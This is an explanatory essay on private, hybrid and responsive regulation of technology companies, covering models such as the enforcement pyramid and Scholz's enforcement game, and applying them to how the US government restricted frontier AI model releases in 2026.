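# Private and hybrid regulation of technology companies, and its use on frontier AI developers

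## What it means for private bodies to regulate technology companies

Regulation means setting rules for conduct, checking whether companies follow them and acting on breaches. Governments do much of this for technology companies through statutes, agencies and courts, but private bodies do a good deal of it too. Companies write rules for themselves and their suppliers, industry associations discipline their members, committees of engineers draft technical standards, and auditors and campaigning groups investigate what companies do. Regulation is private when non-state bodies set the rules, check compliance or enforce them, and hybrid when state and private bodies each do part of the work.

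Both forms are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Moonshot, a Chinese company, is close behind with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi trailed the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer's own service, by about three months. Each of the three American companies has published a frontier safety policy, which sets out its own rules for the safeguards that different model capabilities require.

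### Three tasks and who can do them

For a long time scholars used "regulation" to mean what a government agency does. The Canadian scholar John Willis called such agencies "governments in miniature" because each one made rules, monitored compliance and punished breaches. The legal scholar Colin Scott describes in *Contribution of Transnational Private Regulation to Revisiting Risk Regulation* (2015) how the concept widened as researchers noticed how many other things control what organisations do. The broader definition requires a norm, a source of feedback on compliance and a way of correcting those who deviate, but it doesn't specify who supplies each part.

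A state, a phone company or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) can each set rules for a factory that assembles smartphones, check compliance and penalise violations. In a state, the legislature limits working hours, labour inspectors visit the factory and a court fines the owner. The company whose name is on the phone can regulate the factory through its contracts. Natasha Tusikov's *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes* (2017) describes how Apple sets labour and environmental conditions for its suppliers, has them demonstrate compliance in third-party audits and can end the contracts of those that fail. An NGO has no statute or contract to rely on, but it can publish a code of conduct, interview workers at the factory gate and run a campaign that drives customers away from the brand.

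In practice, different bodies tend to do different tasks. According to Tusikov, the pressure on Apple to raise its standards came mainly from NGOs and customers. Apple wrote the rules, and in 2012 the Fair Labor Association, which companies and NGOs govern jointly, began inspecting factories of Foxconn, Apple's main assembler. Each task can also fail while the others succeed. Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and Economic Globalization* (2010), warn that a code's existence does not guarantee that anyone observes or enforces it.

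### The governance triangle

In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) devised a triangle for mapping such arrangements, with states, firms and NGOs at its corners. They plotted about fifty arrangements on it, most dealing with labour, human rights or the environment. Intergovernmental organisations such as the UN count as states. The NGO corner covers every private actor except the firms that the rules target, so it includes trade unions, student groups and ethical investors.

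The triangle has seven zones. A single group dominates each corner zone (states in Zone 1, firms in Zone 2 and NGOs in Zone 3). Two groups share control in each zone along the sides (states and firms in Zone 4, states and NGOs in Zone 5, and firms and NGOs in Zone 6). All three groups have a significant part in Zone 7, in the middle. An arrangement's position depends on each group's estimated share in governing it, and is closer to the corners of groups with larger shares. Abbott and Snidal treat these positions as approximate because a group may dominate the drafting of a rule but play no part in enforcing it, and because shares change over time.

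Four technology examples give an idea of the range:

- the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a statute with public enforcers, goes in Zone 1;
- Apple's supplier programme goes in Zone 2;
- the environmental and energy standards for computers from TCO Development, a specialised certification scheme, are in Zone 5, where Abbott and Snidal themselves put them;
- the Internet Watch Foundation, which child-protection advocates, law enforcement and industry groups created to combat child abuse images online, fits Zone 7.

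Abbott and Snidal found many schemes in Zones 1 and 2 but only two in Zone 5. Before 1985, nearly all regulation of labour, the environment and human rights was in Zone 1. Company codes and NGO codes multiplied from the mid-1980s, and joint schemes came later. A frontier safety policy would belong in Zone 2, because the developer writes and runs it.

A position on the triangle does not show how strict the rules are or whether anyone obeys them. Zone 2 also groups Apple's programme, which constrains other companies, with frontier safety policies, which constrain the companies that wrote them.

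### Competing rules and uncontested ones

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli sort global rules into four types using two distinctions. The first is whether a public or private body makes the rule. The second is whether the rule prevails by beating rivals in a market or because one body or one agreed procedure decides.

| | Rival rules compete in a market | One body or procedure decides |
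|---|---|---|
| **Public rule-makers** | Agencies of several countries each issue a standard, and producers converge on one, for example because it opens the most desirable market | Governments agree on a rule through an intergovernmental organisation, or their regulators cooperate directly |
| **Private rule-makers** | Companies or groups of companies push rival technologies until one becomes the standard in fact | A single private organisation writes the rule and has no serious rival |

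Competition does not reliably select the best rule. Scott gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which may never have been the most efficient layout but remains in use because it is everywhere and learning a new layout takes effort.

Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their research, which focused mainly on uncontested private organisations, a type that earlier research had largely passed over. Two of these, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), account for 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods. From surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews, they concluded that rule-making inside these bodies is political, though conducted in technical language. A country's companies prevail when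 they learn of a proposal early and agree on a common position. American interests therefore tend to prevail in accounting standards and European interests in product standards, because each side's domestic institutions suit only one of the two fields.

The success of bodies like ISO may not carry over fully to safety rules. Abbott and Snidal distinguish technical standards, which solve a coordination problem, from regulatory standards, which address a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by breaking a rule that all would be better off keeping. A technical standard needs little policing because once most manufacturers use one plug, a manufacturer that ignores it hurts itself. A pollution limit needs checking and enforcement because a factory that ignores it saves money whatever the others do. Safety rules for frontier AI often resemble the pollution limit, since a developer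 that holds back a model for further testing bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a competitor that skips the tests.

### Why private regulation arises

Governments most readily cite expertise as their reason for delegating regulation to private organisations. Büthe and Mattli found that governments delegate partly because common rules bring economic benefits and partly because they have realised that their own regulators often lack the knowledge and resources for complex technical work. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty and many national laws now include preferences for privately written standards.

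Tusikov also points out that the parties to a contract or an informal agreement can amend it sooner than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters particularly where technology changes quickly. But she notes that this flexibility can have drawbacks. The Internet Watch Foundation, for example, compiles a list of suspect websites for internet companies to block, but keeps its criteria secret. Blocklists of this kind sometimes include lawful material, and someone whose site is on one may have no adequate way to appeal.

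Private bodies can also regulate across borders more easily than governments can. Mayer and Gereffi describe how manufacturing moved out of reach of the countries that had regulated it, and by 2000 developing countries accounted for half of the world's manufacturing production. Many of their governments lacked the capacity to regulate the new factories, and some lacked the will because they wanted the investment. But the large companies at the head of the supply chain already controlled their suppliers' prices and quality, and campaigners saw that these companies could impose labour and environmental rules in the same way. Trade law also encouraged private regulation. Abbott and Snidal note that WTO rules are commonly read as limiting governments' freedom to impose standards on how foreign producers make goods, while leaving private buyers more freedom to do so.

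Tusikov notes that companies also adopt private rules to pre-empt government regulation or weaken existing rules. Abbott and Snidal report that some firms responded to the threat of mandatory rules with largely symbolic codes, and that critics exposed some of them as shams. A rule adopted for this reason only has to be strict enough to satisfy the legislators who might otherwise act, and little stops companies from dropping it once those legislators lose interest. Tusikov observes that private regulation is also useful to governments, because it lets them get around stalled or controversial legislation and distance themselves from the result.

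Scholars disagree about how much these reasons explain. *Transnational private regulation* (Verbruggen and Paiement, 2017) reviews a literature in which the most common explanation is that global markets need common rules and states have failed to supply them. The sociologist Tim Bartley argued in 2007 that such needs cannot explain the form that private regulation took. In the labour and forestry cases he studied, certification became the dominant model through political conflict and the compromises that followed. The two accounts are compatible if need explains why private rules appear and politics explains whose rules they are. In that case, expertise and speed may be real reasons for private regulation in general but poor evidence that a particular scheme is good.

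### How a voluntary rule comes to bind

Most private rules are voluntary in that no law requires anyone to follow them. Abbott and Snidal add that pressure from NGOs, customers and industry associations can make the rules mandatory in practice.

Contracts are the most common way to make private standards binding. A standards committee has no legal power over the companies that use its standards, most of which took no part in drafting them. But a buyer can write a standard into a purchase agreement. A supplier that departs from the standard then breaches its contract, and the buyer can sue or switch suppliers. The strength of this threat depends on how much the buyer and supplier need each other. Mayer and Gereffi expect private rules to work best where a large buyer faces small suppliers with few other customers, but they cite research on clothing factories in which any single brand accounted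 for only a small fraction of a supplier's sales. Frontier AI developers are large suppliers with many customers, few of whom could dictate terms to them, although a company that controls something the developers need may be able to.

A market can have the same effect without any one buyer insisting. Scott describes the Master Agreement, a set of standard terms that an association of the major dealer banks drafted for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset). Nobody has to use it, but it has become the normal basis for doing business. It also affects outsiders who never agreed to it, including governments whose debt underlies some of the contracts.

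Much private regulation depends on courts and governments. Private contracts need a legal system that can enforce them, and legislatures sometimes adopt private standards outright. European law also presumes that firms comply with its requirements if they follow certain technical standards, known as harmonised standards. In other cases the state's role is less visible. Tusikov studied agreements under which internet and payment companies act against counterfeit goods and pirated films. The agreements were formally voluntary, but American and British officials had warned the companies to expect legislation or legal action if they refused, and she concludes that the agreements were in effect enforced regulation. The enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of sanctions running from advice up to closure, also relies on the threat of harsher sanctions.

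### Self-regulation, regulation by others, and capture

Büthe (2010), in *Private Regulation in the Global Economy*, distinguishes three groups that can overlap: those who call for private rules, those who make them, and the targets who are meant to follow them. In self-regulation, the makers are also the targets. The jeans maker Levi Strauss adopted a code of conduct in 1991 and other clothing companies soon followed, but Mayer and Gereffi found that these codes had little credibility with outsiders because each company set its own rules and monitored its own compliance. When an industry association writes a code for its members, this is collective self-regulation. One example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a response to the Bhopal disaster.

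In private regulation by others, a separate body makes the rules and has some power over the company it regulates, as Apple has over its suppliers. Outside monitoring can also be added to a code that a company writes for itself, and Mayer and Gereffi regard monitoring by people the company did not control as the most important improvement on the early codes. Hybrid regulation involves the state, which may delegate the drafting of rules to a private body, adopt existing rules or supervise those who apply them. Abbott and Snidal call it orchestration when the state convenes, supports and steers private regulators. Intermediaries, such as auditors, stand between the rule-maker and the regulated firm.

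These differences matter for capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In a 2009 volume of case studies, summarised by Verbruggen and Paiement, Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods found the risk high among global regulators because few outsiders can see what they do or hold them to account. A company that regulates itself has no separate regulator to capture, but it has a conflict of interest from the start. A private regulator of other companies may be independent of them and still serve a narrow interest. Scott warns that powerful companies can use private standards to strengthen their position against suppliers and competitors. In a hybrid arrangement, industry can capture the private body, the public agency that supervises it, or both.

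Outsiders have trouble telling when any of this has happened. Many private regulators publish annual reports, but Tusikov says these are often little more than public relations, without the detail needed to evaluate how the rules work.

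## Responsive regulation: persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

Companies often follow a voluntary rule because they expect something worse if they break it. Responsive regulation is a theory of how a regulator should use that expectation. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which many governments have since drawn on.

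Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long dispute over whether companies obey the law only under threat of tough sanctions or whether gentle persuasion works. Most regulators favoured persuasion, while most of the academics who studied them favoured deterrence. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was right about some companies some of the time. They proposed that a regulator start by persuading, punish a company that takes advantage, and go back to persuading once the company cooperates again, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

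The argument draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork among executives and inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some nursing-home managers agreed to costly changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, while others provided the bare minimum of care. The same manager could be conscientious one month and greedy the next. A regulator that treats everyone as a cheat insults conscientious managers and drives the industry to organise against it. If it only persuades, the cheats carry on. Punishment also takes up time in court that inspectors could spend on inspections. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was believable.

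### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid has a wide base because the regulator should do most of its work there. Ayres and Braithwaite give an example that might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes:

1. Persuasion: the inspector points out a problem and talks the company into fixing it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil fine.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Closure of the plant or temporary suspension of the company's licence.
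6. Permanent loss of the licence.

The regulator moves up a rung when the current one fails, and stops as soon as the company complies. The lowest rungs appeal to the company's sense of responsibility. Fines and prosecution appeal to its interest in money and reputation. The top two rungs stop companies that respond to neither from operating.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. The next level is detailed government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is the same rules with automatic punishment. An industry association that fears the next level has a reason to discipline members whose conduct might trigger it.

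The threat of a severe sanction makes persuasion productive, because a company that can see where refusal leads has a reason to settle early. But the regulator needs milder sanctions too. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air will not do so over a minor breach, because neither politicians nor the public would accept it, and the station knows this. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a threat it can carry out for each level of offence. They also let it increase the penalty with each delay, so that a company does not profit from putting off compliance for months by haggling over every demand.

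Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator to keep these threats in the background. They compare this to a boss giving an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee feels trusted, although the boss could punish any theft. If the boss adds that anyone who pockets the change will lose their job, the employee no longer feels trusted. They criticised OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, because its inspectors routinely imposed petty fines but had no serious sanction in reserve.

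### The enforcement game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) makes the mathematical case for tit-for-tat by treating enforcement as a game between one firm and one agency. The firm chooses to comply or evade. The agency chooses between cooperation (flexible enforcement that overlooks trivial violations) and deterrence (close inspection and strict application of every rule).

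In the example, which concerns air pollution, a firm and an agency in one Californian district agreed on a change to the production process that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. In another district, the two sides fought in court over a similar rule and ended up with an expensive scrubber that cut emissions less. Scholz put rough numbers on these two outcomes and added two hypothetical ones, in which one side exploits the other's good faith. In the table, R (reward), S (sucker), T (temptation) and P (punishment) are the firm's payoffs.

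| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | R: firm pays $2 million a year; pollution falls by 100 tons | S: firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | T: firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | P: firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by deterring. In a single encounter, they therefore end up in the bottom right cell, although both would do better in the top left. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the previous section described for pollution limits.

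Repetition can change the result. Let w be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. It has two components, which Scholz multiplies together: how much the firm discounts money that it will receive or pay later, and how likely it thinks another round is. Suppose that the agency cooperates until the firm evades and then deters in every later round. A firm that always complies gets

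R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A firm that evades gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Complying is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the firm gains by cheating once. The bottom is the difference between its payoff from cheating a trusting agency and its payoff from cheating a strict one. With costs written as negative numbers, in millions of dollars, the threshold is (−1 + 2)/(−1 + 3), or 0.5. Scholz estimated that a typical industrial company of the time had a w of about 0.8. Such a company would comply, because over the life of the game complying would cost it the equivalent of $10 million and evading would cost $13 million.

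Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than permanent retaliation because the agency cooperates again as soon as the firm does. The firm can therefore alternate between evading and complying, but this leaves it worse off than always complying if w is above (T − R)/(R − S), which is also 0.5 with these numbers.

A firm that expects few further rounds is more likely to evade. Suppose the same company thinks it has only an even chance of facing this agency again. Its w falls from 0.8 to 0.4, complying now costs the equivalent of $3.33 million against $3 million for evading, and it evades. In a round that the firm believes is the last, w is zero and no threat of later punishment can deter it. If both sides know in advance which round is last, cooperation can fail from the first round. The agency has no reason to be lenient in the final round, so the firm loses nothing by evading in the round before, and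 the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

A harsher sanction can compensate for a low w. If strict enforcement cost the firm $2 million more, P would be −5, S would be −6 and both thresholds would fall to 0.25, so the company with a w of 0.4 would comply again. But if the firm had to pay the extra $2 million in all four cells of the table, the thresholds would stay at 0.5, because every payoff would fall by the same amount. Scholz likewise argues that the size of a fine matters only insofar as it widens the gap between what an evasive firm pays and what a cooperative one pays.

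### Tripartism as a defence against capture

Cooperation and corruption both depend on repeated dealings between a regulator and a company. An inspector who sees the same managers every month can learn to trust them, but can also learn which of them will pay bribes. In a 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning and when many inspectors had come from that industry. These conditions favour both honest cooperation and capture. Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors, but this also destroys the relationships on which cooperation depends.

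Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which adds a public-interest group to regulation as a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in its negotiations with the company, and can sue or prosecute under the same statute if the regulator fails to act. In a unionised factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, question managers at the closing meeting, receive the report, and be able to take enforcement action if the inspector did nothing. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had recently moved towards such a system.

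The company might capture the public-interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting groups compete for the seat, and candidates within each group compete to represent it, so that anyone who becomes too lenient with the company risks losing the position. This works only if information about the deals circulates widely. The group also needs money and expertise, because attending a technical negotiation does little good if its representative can't follow the discussion.

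They do not consider every kind of capture harmful. A regulator that has come to care about costs may stop demanding a scrubber from a company that has already cut its emissions by other means, and everyone gains. They see harm when the regulator keeps cooperating with a company that evades the rules. Giving a public-interest group the power to prosecute mainly guards against this, though a zealous group could also break up a bargain that served the public well.

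### What the tests show

There is good evidence that tit-for-tat works in artificial settings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which strategies submitted by game theorists played one another for about 200 rounds per match, and tit-for-tat consistently did well because it drew cooperation from many different opponents. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite more than fifty psychological studies in which conspicuous rewards or surveillance reduced people's later motivation. Some of the main experiments used children and college students, so the results may not apply to corporations.

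There is less evidence from real regulators. Grabosky and Braithwaite's study identified a cluster of agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used, including Australia's central bank, which could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and thought they fit the theory's predictions, but acknowledged that the data could not show how effective each agency was. An agency might also leave its powers unused because the industry it regulates has captured it.

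In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They separated two versions of it to measure each one. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator's toughness depends on the company's conduct. The other draws on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repairing harm.

Parker and Nielsen's wider research concerned the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They interviewed 100 ACCC staff, lawyers, compliance advisers and businesspeople, then surveyed Australian businesses about how they saw the regulator and how they managed their own compliance. Seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how companies managed compliance. They found better compliance management and better attitudes among companies that saw it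 as both strong and fair, but only a minority saw it that way.

This supports the theory's account of what motivates companies, though a company already proud of its compliance may simply judge the regulator more kindly. It is less encouraging about the theory in practice, because either the ACCC was not acting as the theory recommends or most companies did not notice. Companies can also believe a regulator is more powerful than it is. The sociologist Keith Hawkins watched British water-pollution inspectors win compliance by hinting at the terrible consequences of prosecution, when the fines were tiny. That approach stops working once a company with good lawyers challenges the threat.

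### Baldwin and Black's objections

The best-known critique from within the field is *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), by the British legal scholars Baldwin and Black. They accept that the pyramid improved on both pure deterrence and pure persuasion, but object that step-by-step escalation does not suit every case.

Critics' most serious objection to using responsive regulation for frontier AI is that a regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates gradually may run out of time to prevent a catastrophe. John Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, describes starting with persuasion as a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions. That answers the objection in principle, but the regulator still has to decide which cases are exceptional before it knows how the company will behave.

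Moving back down the pyramid can also be difficult, because a company that the regulator has just prosecuted may not want to talk. Another problem is that the constant threat of sanctions can make cooperation at the bottom voluntary in name only. Ayres and Braithwaite concede the first problem. On the second, they reply that people can feel trusted by someone who has power over them, as long as that person does not keep mentioning the power.

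Baldwin and Black add that escalation wastes effort on companies that largely ignore the regulator. Competition or industry culture may influence these companies far more. Officials who already know that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice should skip the advice. The counterargument is that regulators are bad at sorting companies in advance. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite found conflicting motives within a single manager, and later researchers questioned whether the reasons for non-compliance are as distinct as such sorting requires. Trying persuasion first risks little when a mistake does little harm, but it is harder to defend where one evasion could do great damage.

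Baldwin and Black also identify gaps in the pyramid. In 2005 they studied enforcement in seven areas for Britain's environment department, drawing on fifty interviews. One area was sea fishing, where boats are mobile, landing sites are numerous and inspectors see only a small proportion of catches. The regulator relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches, and many under-reported. Tit-for-tat cannot work when nobody detects the evasion, and Scholz's basic model assumes that each side knows by the end of a round what the other did. Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to consider not only a company's compliance record but also its way of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. This is a fuller account of a regulator's job, but it gives less definite instructions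 than the pyramid. They also address the concern that it may ask too much of agencies with limited time and money.

### How the US government held back models in 2026

American policy on frontier AI changed abruptly in 2026. The Trump administration had first removed its predecessor's rules on safety reviews, as Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* recounts. Then in April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of partners and warned that hackers could use such abilities against critical networks.

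The White House prepared an executive order in response. It cancelled a signing ceremony in late May after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

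The order provides for a voluntary review of new models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, several agencies had 60 days to design it. The government tests how well a submitted model can carry out cyberattacks. If the model passes a threshold, officials designate it a "covered frontier model" and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* adds that the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation, that the benchmarking process is classified, and that the order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

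Before this system was in place, the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-June to stop foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline within days of unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that about two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

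That same week the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In a memo cited by Gold (2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official denied that it approved releases. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers while it made sure American systems were secure (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

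### Which rungs exist for frontier developers

By December 2026 the American federal government had the bottom of a pyramid and an improvised piece near the top.

| Rung | Position of American frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Present: informal requests and the voluntary review |
| Formal warning | Missing: a voluntary review creates no duty for a developer to breach |
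| Civil fine | Missing from the June order; state transparency laws and the EU's AI Act provide for fines |
| Criminal prosecution | Missing for unsafe releases: the order tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers |
| Suspension | Improvised: export controls took two models offline in June |
| Loss of licence | Missing: developers need no licence, and the order rules out using it to create one |

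Companies' own commitments are also on the bottom rung. They include frontier safety policies and the Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Because there is so little on the middle rungs, officials who fail to persuade a developer may, like the broadcasting regulator, have to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic.

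Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that a regulator's single famous victory over a powerful company could lead others to cooperate without a fight. This fits well with OpenAI's decision to agree to a government request about two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. This is only one case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but complying with a request from a government that has just forced a rival's product offline is not purely voluntary.

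Escalation was much less predictable than the theory requires. A company deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what conduct will bring the next sanction and what will get it lifted. But the benchmarking process was classified, and the order had no criteria for choosing partners. The White House made the request to OpenAI, while the Commerce Department issued the export controls, and Gold found companies confused about who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

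The restrictions also seem to have depended more on what the models could do than on how the companies had behaved. GPT-5.6 was limited because OpenAI and the administration regarded it as comparable to Mythos. Anthropic had warned the government about Mythos, and O'Brien reports that some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the scrutiny that followed. In Scholz's game, a developer that cooperates and meets deterrence anyway gets S, the worst payoff. If developers come to expect this, they have less reason to volunteer bad news about their next model. That would be a serious loss for officials who depend on the companies for much of what they know.

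The government could defend itself with Baldwin and Black's point about catastrophic risks. If a model could help attackers disable a power grid, officials should not have to send a warning letter before they act, and the model's capability is a sensible trigger for action. But this justifies skipping milder steps only above some level of danger. It doesn't justify making developers guess what that level is, or which agency will act when they reach it. Some secrecy about the tests may be necessary, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The government could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the conditions for lifting a restriction.

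The June order also has no equivalent of tripartism. Developers, agencies and the partners they select take part, but public-interest groups have no seat and can't see the classified results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials released a model because it was safe enough or because its developer lobbied well, and the cancelled ceremony in May gives them some reason to ask.

Frontier developers release new models often, which should make them give the future more weight in their decisions. But that weight, w, also depends on whether they expect the same game to continue. An administration that went from removing safety reviews to blocking models could reverse itself again, and a developer that expects this to happen before its next release has less to gain from cooperating now. A developer that thinks one model will give it a decisive lead over its rivals may see the current round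 as the only one that matters.

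## Networked regulation: borrowing other bodies' powers

Many regulators have no severe sanction to put at the top of an enforcement pyramid. An agency may lack the legal power to close a company, the money to fight it in court or the staff to find out what it has done. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) addresses this problem in poor countries, whose regulators often face companies much richer than themselves. It proposes networked regulation, in which several public and private bodies draw on one another's powers.

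### Escalating by adding partners

In a networked pyramid, an idea Braithwaite credits to the legal scholar Peter Drahos, the regulator escalates by enrolling more partners instead of imposing a harsher sanction. The state first leaves the industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in two outside bodies, such as an NGO and a professional association, and if the company still does not comply, it brings in two more. NGOs can also escalate this way. For example, a local human rights group might first name an abuser on its own, then recruit international NGOs, foreign embassies, UN agencies and journalists.

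Braithwaite gives further examples in *Regulatory Capitalism* (2016). A securities regulator in a developing country could have a multinational accounting firm report on a client's compliance and then monitor whether the client fixes the problems. British nursing-home inspectors had few legal powers and little money, but they put their reports online, and banks became reluctant to lend to homes with terrible reports.

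But the regulator does not control the power it borrows. A bank turns a nursing home away because the loan looks risky, so it may keep lending to a badly run home that owns valuable property. Partners also bring their own methods. In Timor-Leste in 2006, Australian police attacked by rock-throwing gangs called in a Portuguese riot unit, whose arrival often made the gangs disperse. The Australians were grateful, but many criticised the unit's alleged brutality towards the young men it arrested.

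A regulator also needs contacts before it can escalate by recruiting partners. Braithwaite draws a network in which only two members have enough links to recruit a series of partners. If those two want the same thing, they can achieve a lot, but perhaps nobody can restrain them. He therefore wants companies, too, to be able to enrol allies against a union or agency that makes ruinous demands.

Braithwaite later changed his advice on escalation in response to Jennifer Wood and Clifford Shearing, who study policing. He advised that a regulator short of power should look first for a partner who can calm the dispute, and only then for one who can punish. He also advised going straight to coercion if that would take less force overall than a series of failed steps. This partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection to step-by-step escalation.

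### Nodes, and how Pfizer used one

Shearing and Drahos helped develop nodal governance, a theory of where this borrowed power comes together. Holley and Shearing's *A nodal perspective of governance* describes a node as a site where people pool knowledge, money and contacts to influence events. It can be an agency, part of a company or an informal group. Researchers study how a node's members think about a problem, what methods and resources they have, and what structure lets them use these. Drahos calls the command centres of such networks superstructural nodes.

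Drahos's main example, in *Expanding Intellectual Property's Empire* (2003), is a campaign by the drug company Pfizer. In the early 1980s, Pfizer wanted stronger patents in developing countries, where makers of generic drugs threatened its markets. But developing countries were using their numbers in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN body responsible for patents, to push for weaker protection. Pfizer's executives backed a plan to move the subject into trade negotiations, where a dispute procedure could enforce whatever governments agreed.

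Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, chaired a committee of business leaders that advised the US trade representative. The trade representative wanted to include intellectual property in the next round of trade talks but had found no real support for this in Europe, Japan or Canada. In March 1986, Pratt and the chairman of IBM formed a group of thirteen large American companies. Their chief executives contacted their counterparts in Europe and Japan, who pressured their own governments. By September, intellectual property was on the agenda for the talks. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, obliges every WTO member to meet minimum standards of intellectual property protection.

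Drahos calls this tactic forum shifting, which means moving a dispute from a body where you are losing to one where you expect to win. The United States shifted forums again in the 1990s. During the talks there had been suggestions that it would ease off separate deals with individual countries if they accepted TRIPS, but it made more of them. Because each agreement set a minimum and allowed stricter protection, the standards could rise from one deal to the next but not fall. Forum shifting favours those who have the resources to negotiate in several places at once.

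Pfizer had no authority over any government, which fits the theory well. But its campaign succeeded only because governments put the subject on the agenda and signed the treaty. This supports the critics, described by Holley and Shearing, who think the nodal approach underrates the state by treating it as just one node among many. Holley and Shearing reply that nodal thinking can also strengthen weak states. Drahos found that patent offices in developing countries could stand up to multinationals only when they enrolled outsiders to help examine patents.

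### Webs of influence

The largest study of how such networks operate is Braithwaite and Drahos's book *Global Business Regulation* (2000). Their paper *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards* (1999) summarises the research, for which they had interviewed 500 influential people since 1990. They chose which fields to study from Grabosky and Braithwaite's earlier study of Australian regulators. They then asked national regulators who the crucial players were at the global level, as the book's chapter *Method* (online edition, 2020) explains.

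They found that standards for safety, the environment and financial security had risen more often than they had fallen. Most other economic regulation had loosened, with intellectual property the main exception. They attribute these changes to webs of influence, in which states, companies, insurers, professions and NGOs put pressure on one another. Each source of pressure may be weak, but someone who uses the right one at the right moment can bring the others to bear as well.

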